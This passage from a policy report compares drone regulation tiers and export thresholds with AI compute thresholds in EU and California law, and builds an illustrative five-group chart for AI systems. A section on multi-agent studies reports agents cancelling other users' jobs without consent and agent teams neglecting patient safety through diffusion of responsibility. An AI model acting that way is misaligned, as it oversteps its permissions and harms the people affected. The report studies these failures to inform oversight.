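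A delivery company with 101 active drones would therefore need a certificate even if its drones were identical to those of a competitor with 100. Fleet size matters because, if every drone flies the same hours and fails equally often, a fleet of 100 has 100 times as many crashes as a single drone. A developer's research budget has no such direct connection to harm. The number of users is more closely connected, since more users generally mean more occasions for a failure to hurt someone.

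Even population density is a useful criterion for only some hazards. The FAA would require drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, but only in the airspace around busier airports or over Category 5 areas. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* objects that population density is a poor proxy for the risk of collisions in the air, because low-flying aircraft can be common over sparsely populated land and rare over some crowded places. The number of users would be a similarly poor guide to the risk that one skilled person misuses a model.

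Part 108 would also move responsibility from the pilot to the organization. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, a company would appoint an operations supervisor, who would be responsible for overall safety and security, and flight coordinators, who would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate from the FAA. The company would train them itself, and if it held an operating certificate, it would also need a safety management system.

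The FAA's proposal fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's first premise, because it makes the company responsible for training, maintenance and cybersecurity. It gives less support to their sample law's use of spending as the only trigger, because the FAA would add duties for the organization while keeping its limits on the aircraft's weight and speed.

### China's scores for management

China's aviation authority assessed how well drone companies were run as well as how risky their drones were. In May 2020 it began a trial of a risk assessment for certifying drones as airworthy, according to the Mercatus Center's *Drone Policy and Industrial Policy in the United States and China*. Officials first combined a drone's kinetic energy with its collision risk, which depended on whether it would fly over crowds or near piloted aircraft. They then combined this with a score for the applicant's management,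 including its staff, training and facilities, and classified the whole system as low, medium or high risk.

The class determined how much of the compliance work the authority did itself. For low-risk systems, applicants did most of it, and officials reviewed only how applicants managed airworthiness. For high-risk systems, officials checked many more areas. A light drone from a badly run company could therefore receive more scrutiny than a heavier one from a well-run company.

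Scoring management is sensible if bad management causes crashes, but it is hard to do fairly. Officials gave five points if an applicant's personnel were competent and none if they weren't, with no objective guidelines for deciding. Management counted heavily in the total, so a few of these judgements could move an application from low risk to high. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center in Virginia, suspected that the authority might use this freedom to favor Chinese companies over foreign ones, though it admitted that this would be hard to prove. The trial ended in June 2021, and the center found no official report of the results.

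Spending, revenue and fleet size avoid this problem because they leave out how well a company is run. But if Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that the danger comes from a developer's conduct, a regulator will eventually have to judge that conduct, including how the developer guards its secrets and whether its safety staff have real authority. With only five to ten companies to assess, officials would know each one, and a company with a low score could easily suspect favoritism.

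## A trial classification of AI systems by group

Premise 5 is that regulators can tier AI oversight the way the Pentagon tiered its drones. A direct test is to draw a chart for AI and sort some systems with it.

The Pentagon's chart combines three kinds of quantity. Weight describes the machine, speed describes its performance, and altitude describes where people fly it, which affects what other aircraft it might encounter. A comparable AI chart needs one quantity of each kind.

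Training compute can take the place of weight because it stays the same wherever the finished model runs. Parameter count is a more literal counterpart to weight, but a poorer guide to how much training a model had. Tested capability can take the place of speed, and the chart below measures it using METR's 50% time horizon.

A deployed AI system's access and permissions are the counterpart of a drone's altitude. They cover what the system can read, what it can change, and whether a person must approve its actions. An operator can change them in minutes, much as a pilot can change altitude. The European Commission already considers similar factors for models that power AI agents, and says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive when it designates a model as posing systemic risk.

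### An illustrative chart

This chart is only an illustration, and no regulator has proposed it.

| Group | Training compute | 50% time horizon on software tasks | Access and permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 10^23 FLOP | Up to 15 minutes | Produces output for a person to read |
| 2 | Up to 10^25 | Up to 1 hour | Also reads outside files and websites |
| 3 | Up to 10^26 | Up to 8 hours | Also changes things, if a person approves each change |
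| 4 | Up to 10^27 | Up to 40 hours | Acts without approval inside one organization's systems |
| 5 | Over 10^27 | Over 40 hours | Acts without approval on outside systems, or anyone can download it |

Three of the compute lines come from existing rules. The lowest is 10^23 FLOP, above which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose. The next two are the EU's threshold for systemic risk and the American states' threshold for frontier models. The other lines are invented. Each group includes its upper limit, so no system falls into a gap like the one at exactly 1,320 pounds in the drone chart.

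The Pentagon uses a drone's maximum weight but its normal altitude to classify it. Classifying an AI agent by its normal permissions makes sense when a company runs the agent itself, but the developer of a downloadable model cannot know what users will connect it to. The chart therefore puts every downloadable model in Group 5 for permissions.

### Five cases

Developers' published figures fill only part of the chart, so most of the numbers in these cases are assumptions.

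The simplest case is a current frontier model that a company uses as a coding agent. METR's longest horizon for a public model in November 2026 was 27 hours, which falls in Group 4. If training took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the middle of the range that fourfold yearly growth implies for this year's frontier, the model's training compute is also in Group 4. Its permissions are in Group 4 too if it edits and runs code on the company's network without approval, but in Group 1 if the company offers it only as a chat assistant.

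The next case is the 30-billion-parameter student model from the earlier example of distillation, which was trained on a stronger model's outputs. Its total under the EU's method was 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, mostly for generating its training text. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), however, developers need not count the computation behind synthetic data that is publicly available. If somebody else had generated and published the same text, the total for an identical model would be 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a twelfth as much. Both totals are in Group 2. Suppose the student has a 10-hour horizon (Group 4) and prepares payments that an employee approves (Group 3).

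The third case is a downloadable model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which another company then trains further with 1% as much compute. The total is 6.06 × 10^25 FLOP, still in Group 3. If the extra training raises the model's horizon from 6 hours to 12, its horizon moves from Group 3 to Group 4. Its permissions are in Group 5 because anyone can download it.

A narrow biological model trained on viral genomes with 10^24 FLOP would be in Group 2 by compute. It cannot attempt METR's software tasks, so its horizon puts it in Group 1. If a laboratory only reads its output, its permissions also put it in Group 1. The Commission's guidelines would probably exclude it, since they exclude models trained with the same amount of compute only to play chess or simulate weather.

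The last case is a team of nine agents that write software, with a person approving each change they make. All nine are copies of one model, which was trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and has a 45-minute horizon. Adding up their training compute would make no sense, because it would count one training run nine times.

The first rule for combining the measures places a system in the highest group that any of the three measures reaches. The second places it in the highest group that all three reach. Under the third, compute creates a presumption about the system's group, which the developer or the regulator can rebut with other evidence.

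| Case | Compute | Horizon | Permissions | Highest decides | All must reach it | Presumed from compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier coding agent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Distilled model | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Downloadable model, trained further | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Narrow biological model | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Team of nine agents | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

### What the combining rule changes

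Suppose demanding duties begin at Group 4. If a system's highest measure sets its group, the duties apply to the frontier, distilled and downloadable models. If all three measures must reach Group 4, they apply only to the frontier model. Under the presumption, they also apply only to the frontier model at first, but a regulator could move the distilled and downloadable models into Group 4 after testing them.

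None of the rules puts the biological model or the team in Group 4. For the biological model, the problem is that the chart's capability column measures software skill. A test of how much the model helps someone design a pathogen might put it in Group 5. The Pentagon's chart similarly leaves out payload. A regulator could add columns for biology and each other hazard, but the rule for combining columns would then matter even more.

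A combining rule also determines how errors add up. Suppose each measure wrongly puts 10% of harmless systems above the line and 20% of dangerous systems below it, and that the errors are independent. With three measures, the shares of wrongly classified systems are:

- highest decides: 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of harmless systems above the line, and 0.2³ = 0.8% of dangerous ones below it
- all must reach it: 0.1³ = 0.1% of harmless systems above, and 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of dangerous ones below

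A regulator who mainly fears missing a dangerous system would therefore place each system in the highest group that any measure gives it, provided the duties are light enough to impose on many harmless systems. But in practice the measures' errors are not independent. All three miss the biological model because none of them concerns biology.

The U.S. Army chose the highest-measure rule for drones, where it does less harm because weight, altitude and speed usually rise together. Larger drones have more power and fly higher, so few have a Group 1 weight and a Group 5 altitude. An AI system's permissions don't depend on its training in this way, since a company can give a weak model access to its payroll. The chart allows 125 combinations of groups (5 × 5 × 5), and all three measures fall in the same group in only five of them.

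Letting the highest measure decide can also put a system in too high a group. A student's toy language model would be in Group 5 as soon as the student put it online, however little it could do. A high group makes some sense for a light drone that cruises at 20,000 feet, because its crew needs to know the rules of that airspace, but auditing the toy model would achieve little.

Requiring all three measures has the opposite problem of classifying some systems too low. The frontier model would be in Group 1 if its developer offered it only as a chat assistant, even though a thief who copied it could give it any permissions. Precautions against theft should not depend on how the developer uses the model.

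### How the EU and California combine conditions

The EU's rule is closest to a presumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model poses systemic risk if tests show that it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The compute threshold only creates a presumption that the model meets the first condition. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the criteria for a Commission decision, which include compute, the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the training data.

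A developer that wants to rebut the presumption must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. Under the guidelines, its duties continue while the European Commission considers the case. The developer cannot argue that its safeguards exempt a capable model from classification, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to meet the duties. Under the illustrative chart, by contrast, restricting a model's permissions could lower its group.

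The EU also has no fixed capability lines like the chart's. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission expects this level to change. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is probably well behind the frontier now, so it may have a fair chance of rebutting the presumption. This moving standard keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but a model that can help someone make a known toxin doesn't become less dangerous when a better model appears. A fixed capability line would suit such lasting hazards better than the EU's standard, which suits hazards that appear first at the frontier.

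If the Commission accepts a developer's arguments, the developer must notify it again when the facts change substantially. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can give new reasons and ask for a reassessment after six months. The European Commission's *Article 52* also requires a public list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders can see how the rule works.

California's SB 53 covers developers of general-purpose models above the compute threshold, and its heaviest duties apply only if the developer is also above the revenue threshold. Neither capability nor permissions affect who is covered. They matter later, because the law, in the text reproduced by AGORA, requires large developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds".

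Permissions also appear in California's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a cyberattack that a frontier model carries out without meaningful human oversight. However, the state only encourages developers to report serious incidents involving models below the compute threshold, so that law would not require anyone to report an incident caused by the distilled model or the team of nine.

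A regulator could also let each measure trigger its own duties instead of combining them all. Koessler and colleagues come close to this when they use compute to select models for scrutiny and capability to trigger safeguards. Permissions could then determine how closely people must supervise a system's actions. The chat assistant would still need protection against theft because of its compute and capability, but it would need little supervision because it cannot act. This approach is less simple than a single group number, but it avoids most of the odd results in the five cases.

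### Five tiers or one line

A tier is useful only if some requirement changes at its boundary. The Pentagon's own training rule had four levels for five groups. An illustrative set of duties for AI might be:

| Group | Duty added at this group |
|---|---|
| 1 | None beyond general law |
| 2 | Keep records of training and known weaknesses |
| 3 | Test for dangerous abilities before release and notify the regulator |
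| 4 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, and protect the model from theft |
| 5 | Pay for a yearly outside audit and get approval before major new uses |

The existing laws use fewer tiers than this. In the EU, general-purpose models need documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Models with systemic risk have further duties. If everything else counts as the lowest tier, the EU has three tiers. California also has three: developers outside the law, frontier developers and large frontier developers.

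Measurement error limits how many tiers are practical. The earlier reanalysis of METR's data found that an error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Group 4 runs from 8 to 40 hours. To be safely above its lower line, a model needs a measured horizon of more than:

8 × 2.3 = 18.4 hours

To be safely below its upper line, it needs less than:

40 / 2.3 = 17.4 hours

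No horizon meets both conditions, so an error of this size could move any model in Group 4 into Group 3 or Group 5. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, covers all three groups. Tiers based on compute can be narrower because the EU's 30% margin matters only near a boundary, but narrow tiers would suggest that compute tracks danger more precisely than it does.

A single threshold would be easier to enforce than two and would leave fewer borderline cases. But a company just above it would face every duty at once, so lawmakers may set it high or keep the duties light. With two thresholds, as in the EU and California, an inexpensive duty such as notification can apply at the lower one and an expensive duty such as an audit only at the higher one.

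Five groups could still be useful as vocabulary. One law might require incident reports from Group 3 upward and another might require audits in Group 5, much as different Pentagon rules have cutoffs at different drone groups. Lawmakers would have to resist adding a duty at each boundary just because the boundary existed.

### What counts as one system

A drone's weight is easy to assign because a drone is a single object. The U.S. Army defines an unmanned aircraft system to include the payload, control station, communications and people, but the system's group depends on one aircraft. In 2010 the Army already envisaged operators each controlling several drones at once and expected small drones to fly in swarms, but a swarm of Group 1 drones would still have been in Group 1.

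AI makes this problem much more common because people can copy a model at almost no cost, alter it, or connect it to other models. The European Commission's guidelines address alterations by defining a model broadly. A model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the developer later builds from that run counts as the same model. A company therefore cannot avoid its duties by renaming a fine-tuned version. The guidelines mention distillation as one reason for the broad definition, so a student model made by its teacher's own developer might also count as part of the teacher, though they do not say so explicitly.

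*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a company that alters someone else's model may become the provider of a separate model if it makes a "significant change" to the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission judges this case by case, but generally presumes a significant change if the alteration took more than a third of the original's training compute.

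In the downloadable case, the threshold is a third of the original 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2 × 10^25. The extra training took 6 × 10^23, about 33 times less. Even the largest ordinary fine-tuning that Heim and Koessler knew of, at 14% of the original run, would take only 8.4 × 10^24. The presumption would therefore rarely apply to fine-tuning, however much the fine-tuning improved the model. The summary from artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives a fixed threshold for models with systemic risk, a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24. Presumably it is for companies that don't know how much compute the original took. The 14% fine-tuning would exceed the fixed threshold but not the proportional one, so a company's duties could depend on whether it knew the original model's training compute.

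California's vetoed SB 1047 would have used only a fixed threshold for fine-tuning, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives as 3 × 10^25 operations. A fixed threshold is simpler, but it would have missed nearly all fine-tuning of models the size of the downloadable one.

Connecting models raises the difficulty Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out, that models can be more dangerous together than apart. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which attackers combined individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that neither model could reliably complete alone.

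### Teams of agents

Srinivasan and colleagues studied teams with a shared goal and no attacker. They compared a single agent with a team of nine built on the same model. In the basic team, a manager divided a software project into eight parts and gave each to a different programmer. The programmers could not message one another. The researchers tested five Anthropic models, running each about 30 times in each arrangement.

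One project was a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the lowest possible average was:

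(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Single agents favored safety more than teams did. Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single Mythos Preview agent, a difference of about 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

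The models ranked differently in a second project, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A regulator therefore couldn't test one agent and subtract a standard amount for teams, or assume that a model safe in one kind of team is safe in another.

Much of the sepsis gap seems to have come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. An AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. On average across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but only 4 points higher once the researchers controlled for the three behaviors. The explanation is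 weaker for the recommender, where the behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to appoint one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. On the sepsis project, this raised the teams' average score by 32 points.

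The study covered only Claude models, and the researchers chose goals that could not all be met. It also compared teams with a single agent, so a large gap shows that the single agent's test result can be badly misleading about the team, but does not prove that the team is dangerous in absolute terms.

Agents that work for different people have other problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had an agent. It measured group performance, which is related to safety but not the same thing. When researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team of agents that could communicate achieved 30%. As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Some GPT and Qwen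 agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run.

In a simulated clinic, each patient had an agent, and the agents competed for urgent appointments. Teams of Opus 5 agents met the needs of both the urgent patient and the patient who lost a slot in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. The teams reached 95.3% after Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent stricter booking instructions, with no change to the model or its training compute.

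None of the chart's measures would distinguish the safer teams from the less safe ones. An agent count would not either, since the sepsis teams with and without a safety lead each had nine agents. For teams, it is better to classify the whole deployment, meaning the models together with their instructions, permissions and division of work. Usually only the operator can test this, so a rule could require the operator to test the finished team and give one person or agent authority over its safety. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would similarly make drone companies appoint a supervisor responsible for the whole operation.

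There are far more deployments than frontier models, and operators change them often, so a regulator could not examine each one in advance. It could reserve advance review for teams that act on outside systems without approval, and check the rest by sampling or after an incident.

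## Designing to a threshold and revising it

A company that knows a threshold can design a product to fall just below it. Technology also keeps changing after lawmakers set a threshold, so one that was sensible at first may later cover the wrong products. Drone regulators have faced both problems, as did the American officials who restricted exports of fast computers in the 1990s.

### Drones that weigh 249 grams

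DJI released the Mavic Mini in 2019 at 249 grams, just under the weight at which hobby drones must be registered in the United States. Buyers like light drones anyway, so that alone doesn't prove that DJI designed it around the rule. The Japanese version is stronger evidence. Japan's threshold was 200 grams at the time, and DJI sold a 199-gram Mavic Mini there with a smaller battery, which cut the flight time from 30 minutes to 18. Few buyers would have wanted that battery without the rule. In 2022 Japan lowered its threshold to 100 grams, and the 199-gram version was no longer exempt.

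A drone's weight can also change after someone buys it. DJI's Mini 3 Pro weighs 249 grams with its standard battery and about 290 grams with an optional larger one, so the choice of battery can determine whether a hobbyist has to register.

How much this undermines a rule depends on the rule's purpose. Two falling drones of the same size and shape land with energy proportional to the square of their weight, so the Japanese Mavic Mini hits the ground with about a third less energy than the standard one:

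1 − (199 / 249)² = 36%

Regulators partly achieved their goal of preventing injuries. But the FAA also wanted to trace owners, and the owner of a 249-gram drone is harder to find than the owner of a 260-gram one, even though the lighter drone, with a good camera, is about as easy to misuse.

The US government has since set another weight threshold. DLA Piper (2026) reports a 100% duty, from 3 September 2026, on imported drones with a maximum takeoff weight above 25 kg. A foreign manufacturer could avoid that rate by removing half a kilogram from a 25.4 kg drone. One of the government's stated concerns was that some foreign drones have built-in data flows that their operators cannot control, but a slightly lighter drone would have the same software. The duty also applies to drones with thermal imagers, and a manufacturer can avoid that criterion only by removing a feature that customers may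 need.

### The review of Group 3

The Department of Defense suspects that its own drone classification distorts designs. In the July 2025 memorandum that exempted Groups 1 and 2 from many rules, it also told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate possible changes to the groups. It singled out the wide range of weights in Group 3, from 56 to 1,319 pounds, as "affecting U.S. product design".

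The memorandum doesn't explain how, but the groups likely influence how heavy companies make their drones. A 60-pound drone and a 1,300-pound drone are both in Group 3. The maker of the 60-pound drone can remove five pounds to move into Group 2, or stay in Group 3 and add hundreds of pounds of fuel and payload without reaching another threshold. The memorandum made the first option more attractive, because a drone that sheds those five pounds is now also exempt from most of the military's airworthiness requirements.

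Splitting Group 3 would help the company with the 60-pound drone, but it would also create a new threshold for companies to design around. If the Pentagon set it at 300 pounds, a company with a 310-pound drone would have the same reason to cut its weight.

The memorandum set deadlines for several other tasks but none for this review, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a result or changed the chart. In November 2025 the U.S. Marine Corps still assigned responsibility for its drones by the same five groups. In July 2026 DRONELIFE reported that a memorandum creating a new Pentagon drone office defined the office's portfolio as aircraft in Groups 1 to 3.

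The review that Congress ordered in the fiscal 2022 defense act had no visible effect, since the Congressional Research Service described the five drone groups as still in use in October 2024. This stability has some value, because "Group 2" in an old contract or training record still means what it originally meant.

### Chips and training runs

LawAI's article *The Governance Misspecification Problem* treats such cases as part of a wider problem, which it defines as a legal rule relying unsuccessfully on a proxy. The rule may be overinclusive, covering conduct that doesn't matter to its purpose, or underinclusive, missing conduct that does.

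One of the article's examples is a 1967 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". It soon became clear that the Soviet Union planned to use a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a circuit. The treaty, as usually read, did not ban this missile because it never completed an orbit, yet it could approach from directions that American early-warning radar did not cover. The United States expanded its warning systems, and in 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that named these missiles.

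Nvidia found a similar gap in the rules for AI chips. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800. The department didn't announce a rule covering those versions until October 2023, a year later, though that rule took effect in less than a week. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular line, she would control it "the very next day".

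Nvidia's redesign is evidence about chips only. Whether any developer has held a training run below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP to avoid regulation is an open question, and a developer that had done so would have little reason to announce it. The incentive is probably strongest for runs that would end just above a threshold. Suppose the exponent b in the scaling law is 0.1. A developer that cuts a planned run from 1.1 × 10^25 to just under 10^25 then accepts only about 1% more avoidable error:

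1.1^0.1 = 1.01

If loss falls with the 0.1 power of compute, a developer that cuts a training run from 5 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP accepts about 17% more loss (5^0.1 = 1.17), which is a large sacrifice to avoid reports and evaluations. Nvidia had a much stronger incentive to redesign its chips to stay under export thresholds, because it otherwise risked losing its Chinese customers.

Outsiders could look for an unusual number of models just below a threshold, like the drones at 249 grams. But public estimates of training compute are rough, and developers have other reasons to limit compute. A regulator could do better with companies' own figures. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that oversight systems should be able to detect when their own measures are losing accuracy, and regularly counting models near the threshold would be an easy way to do this.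 The EU is well placed to do so because developers of most general-purpose models below its threshold must also document their training compute.

### The export line for supercomputers

The closest historical parallel to a compute threshold is the American restriction on exporting supercomputers, which the government feared other countries would use to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined these machines by speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1991 the line was 195 MTOPS. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed it, and the government kept raising the number:

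| Year | Line, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures from 1996 onward are for countries such as China and Russia, where a lower threshold applied to military buyers until August 2000. The threshold rose nearly a thousandfold between 1991 and January 2002, equivalent to doubling about every 13 months.

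Raising the export limit did not solve the main problem, which was that buyers could link ordinary computers together. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *Export Controls* (2000) that people had built such clusters from readily available parts, with speeds of up to 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit was 28,000. The report includes a photograph of a cluster in India, one of the restricted countries. On paper, five computers rated at 14,000 MTOPS each, half the limit, would together reach 70,000.

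Clusters were not perfect substitutes. Officials at Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of the work that a manufacturer's software would normally automate. The Defense Department concluded in a 2001 analysis that a cluster was not comparable to a single fast machine, while the State Department thought clusters had made the controls ineffective. Government experts and industry representatives agreed, however, that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid measure for deciding which machines needed a license. A technical committee had examined three alternatives, but none of them dealt with clusters. The government kept using MTOPS until 2006, when it adopted a different measure of speed.

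The government also justified its revisions badly. Under a 1998 law, the president had to report to Congress before each change on whether other countries sold comparable computers, what military uses the newly freed computers could have, and how those uses would affect national security. The report for the increase to 190,000 MTOPS predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and it named ten companies. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. The prediction had come from industry, and a letter from an industry coalition had prompted the revision. Commerce officials said they had done no formal study of foreign availability because industry had made its case informally.

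A training compute threshold avoids the clustering trick because it counts total operations across all machines. It still becomes outdated as chips and algorithms improve, and according to LawAI's article, any compute threshold will become overinclusive and underinclusive at the same time. Between 2017 and 2021, for instance, the cost of training a simple model to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. Officials mostly faced pressure to raise the MTOPS threshold, but an AI regulator may have good reasons to raise or lower its own.

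### How the drone export line changed in 2026

The Commerce Department also controls exports of civilian drones, mainly according to endurance, the longest time a drone can stay in the air. Until 2026, national security controls covered a drone designed to fly beyond its operator's sight if it could fly for an hour or more, or if it could fly for 30 to 60 minutes and remain stable in gusts of 25 knots or more. A manufacturer of a 45-minute drone could therefore avoid these controls by making it less stable in wind.

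The department changed this in two steps. In January, it relaxed the controls on drones in the 30-to-60-minute class (Federal Register, 2026). Companies could then export these drones without a license to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international forum on export controls, instead of only to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The department acknowledged that its controls had "not kept pace" with the market. It expected the January changes to save only 30 license applications a year.

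The second step was larger. In August the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the office responsible for these controls, raised the endurance threshold from 30 minutes to 3 hours and stopped using wind-gust tolerance as a criterion. The law firm Steptoe notes that the old definition had covered most commercially available drones. Companies can now export drones below the new threshold to most countries without a license if the drones also have a range under 300 kilometers and meet some other conditions.

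To prevent one way around the new threshold, the bureau kept stricter controls on drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers and navigation equipment, whatever their endurance. Otherwise an adversary could buy a cheap drone with a short flight time and remove the valuable sensor. The bureau also kept licensing requirements for military users and uses, and left the missile-related limits at 300 kilometers of range and 500 kilograms of payload.

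The bureau could act quickly because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and invite comments. The January rule took effect at once, and the public could comment for a month afterward. The August rule took effect the day before its official publication. Even so, the bureau made the August change 14 months after a presidential order to speed up drone exports.

### Who can change the AI thresholds

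Article 51 of the EU's AI Act directs the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when technical changes, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, make that necessary. It does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each normally have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. The Act sets no timetable for revising the threshold.

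California uses a fixed timetable but gives its agency less power. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, including the definition of a frontier model. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can change the threshold, and it must pass a new law each time.

| Line | Who can change it | Timetable | Changes so far |
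|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon drone groups | Joint Chiefs of Staff | None | Weights appear unchanged since 2008 |
| US drone export line | Bureau of Industry and Security | None | Relaxed twice in 2026 |
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | European Commission, subject to objection | None | None |
| California, 10^26 FLOP | State legislature | Yearly recommendations | None |

The EU's procedure is probably the faster of the two for AI, though a possible six-month delay is long in a field where compute for notable models grows about fourfold a year. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold without changing the number. California officials have no equivalent power, so if a dangerous model appears at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, they can only recommend that legislators rewrite the definition.

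### A proposed ban at 10^24 FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. An international body would monitor runs above 10^22 FLOP and could adjust the thresholds based on what it learned.

The proposal sets the limit this low to leave a margin of safety. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would cap new training runs slightly below that level. Developers could still build stronger models within the limit by improving their algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, developers could match a 10^26 FLOP model using 10^24 FLOP in a little over four years. The proposal would therefore restrict research on algorithms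 to keep the limit useful for longer.

Existing models complicate any ban. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and people had already downloaded many of them. The proposal treats their use as impossible to prevent and would instead ban further training of these models with more than 10^23 FLOP.

The proposal would require monitoring many university laboratories. It estimates that a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which comes to about $5,400 at the $2 per chip-hour that Clark assumed. A run at the banned level would cost only about a hundred times as much. The agreement would prevent much useful work for little gain in safety if superintelligence is still far away, but a threshold that only requires a safety report is far too weak if it is close. The disagreement is mostly about how close superintelligence is, which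 better measurement of compute cannot settle. The plan also depends on restricting research ideas, which are much harder to trace than tens of thousands of chips.

An earlier proposal shows how quickly a fixed ban can become more restrictive. *Taking control* (2023) also recommended starting with a ban at 10^24 FLOP, partly because the vast majority of AI development used far less. Within two years, dozens of models had passed that level. Under the proposal, however, an international body would update the number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals for outright bans, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range that suggests their authors disagree about where the danger begins.

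### Scheduled reviews, formulas and agency discretion

Companies want to know the rules before they commit money to a product, but a threshold that stays fixed long enough for planning may stop tracking the risk. How much certainty matters depends on what the threshold triggers. A developer loses a few days of staff time if it unexpectedly has to notify a regulator, but may lose a training run worth $100 million if it unexpectedly falls under a ban.

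If reviews are scheduled, companies know when the threshold might change. The right interval depends on how quickly the threshold becomes outdated. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model built at the threshold one year from now will have the abilities of a model three times its size today, and one built in four years will have those of a model 81 times its size (3^4). A yearly review keeps the error tolerable for a filter that only selects models for testing, but a review every four years would be nearly useless. The Pentagon's reviews show that ordering a review does not guarantee a decision. It would help to set a deadline for publishing the result and to require reasons for keeping the threshold unchanged.

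Automatic adjustment by formula avoids that problem, and companies could calculate the threshold years ahead. But the formula would need a direction. To keep pace with the largest models, the threshold should rise about fourfold a year. To keep covering the same abilities, it should fall about threefold. After two years, a threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP would be at one of two very different values:

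- rising with the frontier: 10^26 × 4² = 1.6 × 10^27
- falling with the compute needed for a given ability: 10^26 / 3² = 1.1 × 10^25

The two results differ by a factor of 144. To choose between them, a legislature must first decide whether to look for new dangers at the frontier or keep known dangers under supervision. Any fixed rate also will not account for sudden changes, such as the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

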